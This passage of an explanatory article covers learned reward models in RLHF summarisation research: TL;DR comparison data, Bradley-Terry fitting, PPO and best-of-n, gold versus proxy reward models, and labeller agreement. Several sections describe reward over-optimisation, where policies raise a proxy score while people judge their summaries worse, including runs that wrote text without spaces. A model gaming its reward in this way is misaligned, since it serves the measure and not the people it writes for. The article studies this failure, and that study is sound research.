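# Learned reward functions as ground truth in summarisation finetuning experiments

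## What is a learned reward function, and what does it stand in for?

A reward function assigns a number to a machine learning system's output, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. An ordinary reward function is a rule that a programmer writes, while a learned reward function is a neural network fitted to examples of human judgement. Researchers use learned reward functions to finetune language models for summarisation because nobody has a formula for a good summary, and because a single training run can produce a million summaries, far more than anyone can pay people to read. The network, called a reward model, takes a text and a candidate summary and returns one number.

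A post on a Reddit wedding-planning forum shows what that number has to represent. The writer is going to look at wedding dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in the shop and cause offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A reports that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Of the seven people who compared the two, four chose A and three chose B.

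In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) present this pair as a hard case, picked by hand from ten pairs on which people disagreed. They judged A inaccurate, because the writer never says outright that she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but missing the gist of the post. A reward model has to give each summary a score even when people disagree about which is better.

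### The TL;DR task

That 2020 experiment, run at OpenAI, supplied the task and the data for much of the later work. Reddit users put "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues began with an existing collection of about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then kept only posts whose summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length, since a longer summary can hold more of the post. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and they held out roughly 5% for validation. The writer's own summary serves as the reference summary.

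"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used Reddit posts instead of the more common news dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, because its labellers, the people paid to compare summaries, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary that came with it. Copying sentences works badly on Reddit posts.

Labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without having seen the post, then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of importance, and stated that there were no firm rules for trading one against another. OpenAI reported using about 80 contractors and released 64,832 comparisons. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 21,111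 posts, 81 summary-writing policies and 76 annotators in the released data.

Most pairs received a single label. If the wedding post had been one of those, the data would contain only one person's choice of A or B, with at most a low confidence rating as a sign that another person might well have chosen differently.

The dataset people download no longer has 64,832 pairs. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the experiment with open code and trained on 92,858 pairs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 93,000 training pairs and 86,000 for validation, some of them on news articles. Two experiments both described as training on "the TL;DR comparisons" may therefore have used rather different amounts of data.

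### Why counting shared words was not enough

Before learned rewards, the usual automatic score for a summary was ROUGE. The workshop paper *ROUGE* (2004) defined it as a set of counts of the single words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with human-written summaries. ROUGE takes little compute and needs no training, but it measures resemblance to one particular text, which may not be a very good summary.

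Another post in the Stiennon paper comes from a young man going on his first date, at the beach. The reference summary calls him "terrified". A finetuned policy wrote that he was "a bit nervous and excited", which is nearly the post's own wording. ROUGE compares the summary only with the reference, not with the post, so those words add nothing to the score. Finetuning on reference summaries has a similar weakness, because the training loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym.

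A score with such flaws can still be useful if it ranks summaries roughly as people do. ROUGE matched labellers' choices on about 57% of pairs from ordinary finetuned models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for the better summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a score fitted directly to what people choose.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one item beats the other. For a post $x$ and summaries $A$ and $B$,

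$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already finetuned on reference summaries and added a new output layer that returns a single number. Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

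Suppose the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The gap is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the model predicts that 62% of labellers would choose A. The loss on this pair is 0.47 if the labeller chose A and 0.97 if the labeller chose B, and the second case also produces a larger correction to the network's weights. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote should be, not how much better one summary is. If all seven votes on the wedding post went into training and the network could fit that pair freely, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. A tiny flaw that every labeller notices would produce a huge gap, but there would be no gap for a serious flaw that half of them miss.

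Huang and colleagues report scores for one post, by a man who has fallen for a friend while living with his girlfriend. Their largest reward model gave −6.7 to the rambling output of a model with no finetuning, −3.4 to a summary from the starting policy (the model before reward optimisation), −1.7 to the reference summary, which the man wrote himself, and 2.9 to a summary from a policy trained on a reward model. Taken literally, the 4.6-point gap between the last two scores means that 99% of people would prefer the trained policy's summary to the man's, but this figure is calculated from the scores rather than measured by polling people. Huang and colleagues also found that their reward models were right more often when the gap was larger, but that accuracy did not follow the predicted curve closely.

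### The constant that training leaves open

Only differences between scores enter the loss. Add 100 to the score of every summary of the wedding post, so that A gets 101.2 and B gets 100.7, and the gap is still 0.5, the prediction still 62% and the loss still the same. One can do this with a different constant for every post:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

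We cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$ with any number of comparisons, because each comparison is between two summaries of the same post. The effect appeared when Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. The model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while its accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores after training so that reference summaries average zero. They shift every score in the dataset by the same constant, so the reference summary for a single post can still score above or below zero, as the one in the example above does at −1.7.

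How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither pairwise accuracy nor the choice of the best response. The difference between two policies' average rewards is also unaffected if both summarise the same posts, since the constants shift both averages equally. The constants do matter when scores are compared across posts, as when picking the best thousand summaries from a mixed pile, because the loss does not guarantee that those scores are comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the lowest of several reward models' scores for a summary is also unsafe, because each model may have learned a different constant. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards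 zero.

The level of the scores seems to carry some information about which prompts have good responses, even though training on comparisons doesn't require the networks to learn this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. On a set of news summaries, the subtraction made the selected responses cover less of the important content for five of the six reward models they tried.

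### When no single score fits

The recipe also assumes that choices line up along one scale. If A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, then A must beat C by 1.0, which means labellers choose A over C 73% of the time. But labellers might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its coverage, and C over A because it reads better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry score reproduces the choices if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that the score is then unique up to an additive constant.

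When the condition fails, training still returns a score, but that score is only the best compromise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this compromise depends on which outputs people happened to compare. Two teams with the same labellers and unlimited data could therefore end up with different reward models because they sampled their summaries from different policies. In the original project, Stiennon and colleagues sampled without a plan. They say they chose whichever policies seemed best at the time, and by the counts in their appendix, more than two in five of the final comparisons included a reference summary. So even if labellers made no mistakes, "the reward function that labellers have" may not refer to a single function.

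### Training a policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, researchers finetune the policy, the language model that writes the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole of it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely, over a million rounds. The quantity it maximises has two parts:

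$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to summary $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting policy. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The main runs used 0.05, which subtracts about 0.35 points of reward from a summary that has become a thousand times more likely. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7 points.

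Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some support. If the penalty is too weak, the policy over-optimises, meaning that the learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the summaries falls. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. It limits how far the policy can shift to exploit them, and it penalises real improvements as much as exploits.

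The penalty is also weaker than it may look. The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the same gap of 0.5 makes the ideal policy multiply the odds of A against B by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A predicted vote of 62 to 38 among people becomes near-certainty in the policy's output. Real training runs stop short of this solution but move in the same direction, which explains how small errors in a reward model can have large effects on what a policy writes.

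The unknown constant $c(x)$ also cancels out of the solution. Adding it to the reward multiplies the weight of every summary of a post by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this as a lemma that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

### Choosing the best of n

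Best-of-$n$ sampling optimises against a reward model without further training. It draws $n$ summaries from the starting policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the choice of summary unchanged, whereas PPO's updates depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

Best-of-n also moves the output distribution, and a standard formula says how far:

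$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible summaries by reward and letting $u$ be a summary's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, but the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for $n = 8$, 3.2 for $n = 64$ and 5.2 for $n = 512$. By this measure, best-of-$n$ sampling would need more than three million draws to move as far as the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy did.

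Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Earlier papers had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$ (about 0.69), its value when the better output always wins, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws, $n$, increases. The formula is nearly exact when no output is likely enough to appear twice among the $n$ draws, which is probably true of most sampled summaries of 30 or 40 tokens.

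Two methods can move the same distance from the starting policy but optimise the reward by different amounts. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average reward, but that PPO had moved further from the starting policy to reach that reward.

### Four verdicts on the same pair

A reward model's score can stand in for several things, and researchers differ in which one they treat as the ground truth in their experiments.

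A learned reward function ultimately stands in for what the researcher wants from a summary. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", where a good summary faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. They hired labellers only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. OpenAI stated that the method optimises for a behaviour someone has already defined and does not determine what that behaviour should be.

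Labellers' choices are themselves only a proxy for what researchers want. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an earlier attempt in which the researchers asked labellers to ensure accuracy. The labellers favoured sentences copied whole from the source, so the models learned to copy, which was not what the researchers wanted. A good fit to the labels does not reveal this problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a Bradley-Terry score perfectly fits any consistent habit, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats.

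A gold reward model is a fixed reward model whose scores an experiment treats as the truth. It may have been trained on labellers' comparisons, but labellers' judgements cannot override its scores during the experiment. Stiennon and colleagues used no gold model, since people judged their finished policies.

The proxy reward is the learned score that the policy is optimised against. It is trained on a limited sample of judgements, either from people or from a gold model. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in the Stiennon experiment agreed with a single labeller on about 70% of pairs of summaries.

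Suppose a gold model scores summary A of the wedding post 0.3 above B, close to what a vote of four to three implies, and a proxy trained on fewer comparisons scores B 0.5 above A. A policy trained on the proxy will drift towards summaries like B. In an experiment that treats the gold model as ground truth, this is simply an error. If the truth is what labellers choose, three of the seven labellers preferred B, as the proxy does, and A won by only one vote. If the truth is what the researchers wanted, neither score reflects the faults they had found in both summaries.

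## How does an experiment make a reward model its ground truth?

After training a policy, a researcher needs a number for how good its summaries are. The easiest one to get is the proxy reward, which the training run has already computed. Using it as ground truth defines a good summary as one that training rewarded, so a rising score shows that the optimiser works but not necessarily that the summaries have improved. In two runs by Huang and colleagues, policies with one billion parameters each drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned a higher reward, even after the penalty for drifting. But GPT-3.5, acting as a prompted judge (a general language model asked which of two summaries is better), chose their summaries over the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had begun to write strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

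The proxy reward is an even weaker measure if the reward model changes during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the reward model as the policy learns, with a loss term that widens the gaps between scores. On a dialogue task, the updated model gives higher average rewards than a frozen one gives in an ordinary run. Two different networks produced those averages, so the difference could come from better responses or from a reward model that gives higher scores. For TL;DR, the paper reports GPT-4's judgements instead, and the win rate rises from 75.3% to 81.6%. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), an experiment on chat data, has a milder form of the problem because it uses one list of reward models both to label training pairs and to compute win rates. If the same model does both jobs, a high win rate may reflect little more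 than successful optimisation of that model's scores.

Other researchers score the finished policy with a reward model that was not used in training, usually one fitted to people's comparisons. Here "true" means what people would say, and the evaluator's score estimates that. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two such evaluators on an instruction-following task. One search method raises Llama-3-8B's average score from −0.68 to −0.56 on one evaluator but lowers it from −9.15 to −9.53 on the other, so at most one of these results can match what people would say.

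In the relabelling design, the researcher starts with a dataset of comparisons and replaces the labellers' choices with a gold model's. The proxy learns from these new choices, and the policy learns from the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's output, and the researcher treats those scores as correct by definition.

A gold reward model's scores are true by stipulation when that model supplied the labels used to train the proxy. Any disagreement between the two is then the proxy's error, because the proxy had no other target. If people supplied the labels, both models are imperfect predictors of human judgement, and a disagreement does not show which is wrong. The word "gold" alone does not establish that scores are true by stipulation, since Ding and colleagues also use it for their two instruction-following evaluators, neither of which supplied the labels behind the method.

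It is easiest to see that an experiment stipulates its ground truth when the gold model clearly doesn't measure quality. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had models continue film reviews, and its gold reward was the log-probability that a classifier gave to "positive" minus the log-probability it gave to "negative". A continuation ending "I still find this film a very enjoyable movie" scored 5.4, and one about failing to find the film's trailer scored −3.3. A positive review is not necessarily a better one, but the experiment still works because it tests whether a method can discover what the gold model rewards from comparisons alone. The same logic applies to TL;DR, but it is easier to forget there because the gold model's scores do look like judgements of summary quality.

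### Relabelling step by step

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in 2022 to study over-optimisation. The paper's basic TL;DR set-up has five steps.

1. Finetune a model with 410 million parameters on the reference summaries. It comes from Pythia, an open family of language models in many sizes, and serves as the starting policy.
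2. Score both summaries in every TL;DR comparison with the gold model. The one with the higher score becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected", whatever the labeller said.
3. Train the proxy on the relabelled pairs, beginning from the same finetuned 410-million-parameter model.
4. Train the policy against the frozen proxy for 256 updates of 512 summaries each, about 131,000 summaries in all.
5. Score the finished policy's summaries and the reference summaries with the gold model. Success is the share of posts on which the policy's summary scores higher.

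The gold model is not used in step 4. The policy can learn the gold model's preferences only through the proxy, which was trained on those preferences only for pairs from the 2020 project. Once the policy starts to write unfamiliar summaries, the proxy has to extrapolate. The design therefore keeps the distribution shift of a real project (the difference between the summaries a reward model was trained on and those it must now score), but replaces people with a network that can score any summary.

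Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how stale a policy's training data can be by having policies generate between 1 and 64 batches of summaries before learning from them. Normally a policy generates one batch, learns from it and only then generates the next. Doing both at once saves hours of computing, but the policy then learns from summaries generated by an older version of itself. PPO did best with one batch, and its gold win rate fell as the number grew. The gold win rate fell less for online DPO, which samples two summaries per post and learns to favour the one with the higher proxy reward. When a 2.8-billion-parameter policy learned from summaries one step old, it matched the gold win rate of ordinary training in about 25% less time. A fixed target is enough for comparing algorithms like this, whether or not people would agree with it.

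The baseline for these win rates is how often each policy beat the reference summaries before any reward training. The 410-million-parameter policy did so on 25.4% of posts, the 1-billion one on 26.8% and the 2.8-billion one on 35.2%. A final win rate of 50% would therefore be a gain of 24.6 percentage points for the smallest policy but only 14.8 for the largest.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tracked drift, but in place of KL divergence they used the starting policy's perplexity on the new summaries, which measures how improbable the summaries are under that policy. KL divergence also rises when a policy's output becomes less varied, but perplexity does not capture this change. A policy that repeatedly wrote the same very ordinary summary would have low perplexity even though it had moved far from the starting policy.

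In a chatbot experiment from the same paper, GPT-4o labels the training pairs and then judges the finished model's responses against human-written ones. The win rate rises from 31.8% to 57.2%. GPT-4o has the same two roles as a gold model, though Noukhovitch and colleagues don't call it one.

### Where the gold model came from

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe their gold model as a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from Huang and colleagues' reproduction. The 6.7 billion is probably a slip, because the largest model in that reproduction has 6.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI's 2020 model had 6.7 billion.

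Huang and colleagues trained their reward model from a Pythia model in the usual way, with one pass through their human comparisons. On validation pairs, it matched the labeller's choice 68.9% of the time and GPT-3.5's choice 76.7% of the time. These pairs were a fairly hard test because they covered 241 combinations of summary-writing policies, compared with 47 in the training data.

If the gold model also agreed with labellers on 68.9% of the training pairs, relabelling would reverse about 29,000 of the 92,858 labels. The real number is probably lower, because the gold model was trained on those pairs. Within the experiment, none of these reversals is an error, because the gold model's label is correct by definition, even where every labeller would have chosen the other summary.

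The stipulated ground truth also depends on the random seed used to train the reward model. Huang and colleagues' four seeds gave networks of nearly equal accuracy, but these may misjudge different pairs, so another seed would have given a somewhat different ground truth. One precaution is to use more than one gold model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two, whose scores correlate at 0.925 on reference outputs, and also reports its main comparisons under each one alone. The comparisons come out in the same direction under both models, which rules out a quirk of one network as the cause but not a fault that both share.

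### Gold models in work since 2024

Much of the recent TL;DR work with gold models studies how to steer a large model while it writes, without changing its weights. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the gold model is a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 fitted to the human comparisons, and it relabels the pairs. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 then learns from the new labels. The reward for a piece of text is the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned GPT-2 to its probability under the untuned one, so there is no separate proxy network. At each step, the large model writes four different five-token continuations for each of four partial summaries, and the method keeps the best four of the sixteen. The reported result is the mean gold score on 1,000 test posts.

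Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, first train a reward model on the gold labels. They then add a network that learns from that model's scores to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary. They again use mean gold score as the outcome.

Ding and colleagues replace the beam of partial summaries with a tree search. Their Llama-2 gold model reached 72% validation accuracy, and they say that "given this imperfect performance" they relabelled the data to make the evaluation more accurate. If accuracy means agreement with people, relabelling cannot improve it, because it makes the training labels agree with the gold model without improving the gold model itself. Zhou and colleagues also blur the distinction between agreement with the gold model and agreement with people when they describe their gold model's 73.6%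 accuracy as a strong correlation with human judgements. That accuracy matters for whether the result carries over to people, but not for whether a method recovers the gold model's preferences.

The headline result of *W2S-AlignTree* is a rise in the gold score of Llama-3-8B's summaries from 1.89 with the beam method to 2.19, "a relative improvement of 15.9%". The difference of 0.30 is meaningful, but the percentage isn't, because the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the difference unchanged but reduce the percentage to 2.5%. On GPT-2 XL the unguided score is −0.08, so a percentage improvement over it would be meaningless.

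Other TL;DR experiments use an existing reward model as the gold model instead of training one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter general-purpose reward model, and so does part of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). This saves work and lets different laboratories measure against the same standard. However, Skywork was not trained on the TL;DR labellers' choices, so the experiment's ground truth is further from their preferences.

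The design is also used outside summarisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large model on Reddit stories and preferences inferred from users' votes, then uses it as the gold evaluator. This model compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one, and its comparisons are used to train a range of smaller proxies.

### Fixed or sampled labels

A gold model gives each of two summaries a score, and the researcher has to turn the scores into a label. Noukhovitch and colleagues always choose the summary with the higher score, as does *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*. Zhou, Liu and Ding and their colleagues instead sample the label at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap between the scores. If the gold model scores summary A of the wedding post 0.3 above B, the fixed rule always chooses A, while sampling chooses B 43% of the time, so a dataset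 with only one label for the pair may well record B.

The two rules teach the proxy different things. Let $\Delta$ be the gold model's gap on a pair and $d$ the proxy's. With sampled labels, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(d) = -\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(d) - \sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - \sigma(\Delta)$$

The slope is zero at $d = \Delta$, so a flexible proxy with enough data would recover the gold model's gaps exactly. With fixed labels the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows. These labels record which summary the gold model scores higher but not by how much, so a pair it separates by 0.01 counts as much as one it separates by 5. In practice the proxy's gaps don't grow without limit, because training lasts one pass and all pairs share the same weights.

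Fixed labels can affect the policy as well as the proxy. PPO balances the proxy's score gaps against a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If fixed labels widen those gaps, the same penalty coefficient restrains the policy less, so two experiments with the same gold model could end at different distances from the starting policy.

Sampling labels also has drawbacks. A proxy identical to the gold model would still disagree with many sampled labels, so its accuracy on them would look poor, and a proxy needs more pairs to learn the same ranking. Zhou and colleagues sample "to mimic human feedback", but this mimics only people who disagree at random, at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Random disagreement does not reproduce a shared habit, such as the early OpenAI labellers' liking for copied sentences.

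### How much larger the gold model is

Researchers make the gold model larger than the proxy because a proxy of the same size, with the same training and plenty of labels, might copy it almost perfectly. A policy could then optimise the proxy very hard without lowering the gold score, and the experiment would make reward training look safe. Noukhovitch and colleagues' gold model has about 17 times as many parameters as their smallest proxy and 2.5 times as many as their largest. Zhou and colleagues' gold model has about 56 times as many as their proxy.

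*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explicitly requires the gold model to be more capable than the proxy. It therefore uses Skywork as the gold model when the policy and proxy have 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial OpenAI model, when they have 2.8 or 3 billion. This keeps a capability gap at every size, but it also means that small and large policies are judged against different ground truths. If a method helps small policies more than large ones, the reason may be the size of the policy or the change of gold model.

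The difference in size between the proxy and gold reward models is meant to represent the difference between a reward model and people, and nobody knows which size ratio does this best. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger proxies let a policy reach the same gold win rate with less drift. One would expect this when a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia imitates a 6.9-billion-parameter one more closely than a 410-million-parameter one can. But human judgements don't come from a larger Pythia, so making a reward model bigger may bring it closer to them more slowly, or only up to a point.

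### Mean score or win rate

The experiment must then combine the gold model's scores for a thousand summaries into one result. Zhou, Liu and Ding and their colleagues take the mean, while Noukhovitch and colleagues count wins. These methods can give opposite results even with the same gold model and summaries.

Suppose a new policy and an old one summarise the same three posts. The new policy's gold scores are 0.1 higher on two posts and 2.0 lower on the third. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each change.

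| Post | Change in gold score | Does the new summary win? | Predicted share of votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | yes | 52% |
| 2 | +0.1 | yes | 52% |
| 3 | −2.0 | no | 12% |
| All three | −0.6 on average | 67% | 39% |

The new policy is clearly better by win rate, with two wins out of three, but worse by mean score. The last column shows why: voters would be almost evenly split on the two wins and close to unanimous on the loss. If the gold scores described people correctly, the new policy would get 39% of the votes. A win rate computed from gold scores counts every win as if the vote were unanimous, so it does not predict how people would vote.

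Neither win rate nor mean gold score is always the better measure. Win rate depends only on which of the two scores for each post is higher, so it suits cases where the size of the gap means little, such as when a gold model's predicted percentages are unreliable. But it hardly changes when a few summaries get very low scores, and it barely distinguishes between policies that beat the reference summaries almost every time. The mean does reflect those very low scores, but a handful of extreme scores can dominate it, and its scale differs between gold models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports gold score, win rate and KL divergence together, which would reveal a conflict like the one in the table.

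### What the design buys and what it assumes

The first benefit of a gold model is that it saves time and human labour. In their comparison of model sizes alone, Noukhovitch and colleagues evaluated 35 finished policies, covering five combinations of policy and proxy at seven levels of staleness each. Having people compare 1,000 summaries from each policy would take 35,000 judgements, more than half the number in OpenAI's original release. The gold model can score the same summaries in an afternoon or so, and can also evaluate the policies at many points during training.

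Gold scores are also repeatable. Anyone who downloads the same gold model and scores the same summaries should get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. Scores from a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 Nano are less repeatable, since its owner can change or withdraw the model.

This design is useful because researchers can measure the proxy's error exactly by comparing its scores with the gold scores, without noise from careless or outvoted labellers. Only sampling error remains. For example, a win rate near 50% on 1,000 posts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

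Researchers can make this measurement on the policy's own summaries, where it matters most. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns that a model's agreement with labels on the original stories does not establish that its preferences are reliable on what a policy writes later. The summarisation results of Ding and colleagues include such a failure. One of their baselines draws 16 summaries from Llama-3-8B and keeps the one that the GPT-2 guide rates highest. This lowered the mean gold score from 1.57 without selection to 1.43, a drop they could measure without collecting any human judgements.

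Using a gold model as ground truth assumes that preferences are consistent. Because the model scores each summary separately, its preferences cannot be circular, as labellers' can. Its scores also don't vary with fatigue or different readings of the instructions. Sampling labels from those scores adds noise, but the labels are still based on a single scale. Methods that depend on such a scale therefore face easier conditions than they would with a group of labellers.

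Using a reward model as ground truth also assumes that a network like the proxy can learn the preferences. In the Noukhovitch experiment, the gold model and the proxy are both Pythia models that were trained on the same reference summaries before being trained on any comparisons. A Pythia network can therefore represent whatever features of a summary affect the gold model's score, and a smaller one has a fair chance of learning them. Human labellers may choose a summary for reasons that a Pythia network can't represent.

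Stipulating that a reward model is the ground truth also means that none of its scores can count as mistakes. If Huang and colleagues had declared the reward model behind their two failed runs to be gold, the policies that wrote without spaces would have counted as successes.

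## How often does a reward model agree with people about summaries?

People often disagree with each other about summaries, so an accuracy of 73% is not as low as it may sound for a network whose scores an experiment treats as the truth. Stiennon and colleagues gave some pairs of summaries to several people and counted how often two of them chose the same summary, leaving out pairs on which either person was indifferent. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

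Two labellers agreed on 72% of the shared pairs in the training data. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter starting policy, where the researchers did most of their own labelling, a labeller agreed with a researcher 77% of the time and two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 73% figure has a standard error of four points, so the difference between these two rates may be due to chance.

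Agreement varied widely around these averages. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from the starting policy and the other was the reference summary. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both came from the same optimised policy, sampled with a lot of randomness. When they had discussed the pair, agreement rose to about 95%. Many disagreements may therefore have come from details that one reader missed, though discussion also lets one person persuade the other.

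### What does a gold model's accuracy mean?

Papers that use a reward model as ground truth on TL;DR usually report its validation accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it prefers the summary that the labeller chose. Most pairs have one label, so this mainly measures agreement with a single person. Ding and colleagues report 72%, and Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both report 73.6%.

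Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, report 75.9% agreement with people for a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had a second language model mark good and bad passages in each summary, so that the policy was rewarded for parts of a summary as well as the whole. This raised the average reward score from 3.25 with ordinary PPO to 3.88. However, the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the reported score, so it was the proxy, not a separate gold model. The human ratings they collected for 200 posts are better evidence, and these also favoured the new method.

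Liu and colleagues say that the 73.6% and a sentiment classifier's 92.8% accuracy both show "a strong alignment with human judgment". That is fair for the classifier, but the summary model ranks more than a quarter of pairs differently from the labeller. Whether its alignment is strong depends on how many of those differences are the labeller's mistakes.

### The noise ceiling

We can estimate this from the rate at which labellers agree. Suppose that every pair has a better summary and that each labeller picks it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

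$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.72)-1}}{2} \approx 0.83$$

Each labeller is right about 83% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 83% of single labels. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A model that is right with probability $q$ also matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = 0.736 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.736-(1-p)}{2p-1} \approx 0.86$$

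So 73.6% agreement with single labels implies about 86% accuracy on the underlying truth. The same calculation gives 83% for Ding and colleagues' model and 89% for Cao and colleagues'.

The 73.6% model disagrees with the labeller on 26.4% of pairs. By the same estimate, the model is right and the labeller wrong on 14.4% of pairs, and the reverse is true on 12.0%. Relabelling the data with this model would raise label accuracy slightly, from 83% to 86%. Relabelling with a 72% model would leave accuracy unchanged, because such a model is right as often as one labeller.

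### How far to trust the calculation

The calculation uses only agreement rates, so "right" can only mean the choice most labellers would make. If labellers share a bad habit, such as the early OpenAI labellers' preference for copied sentences, they agree more often and appear more accurate, and so does a reward model that learns the habit from them.

The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is clearly false. To see how much it matters, let $g$ be how lopsided a large vote on a pair would be, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. The wedding post, with its vote of four to three, would have a $g$ of about 0.14. If labellers still judge independently,

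$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+\overline{g^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1+\overline{g}}{2}$$

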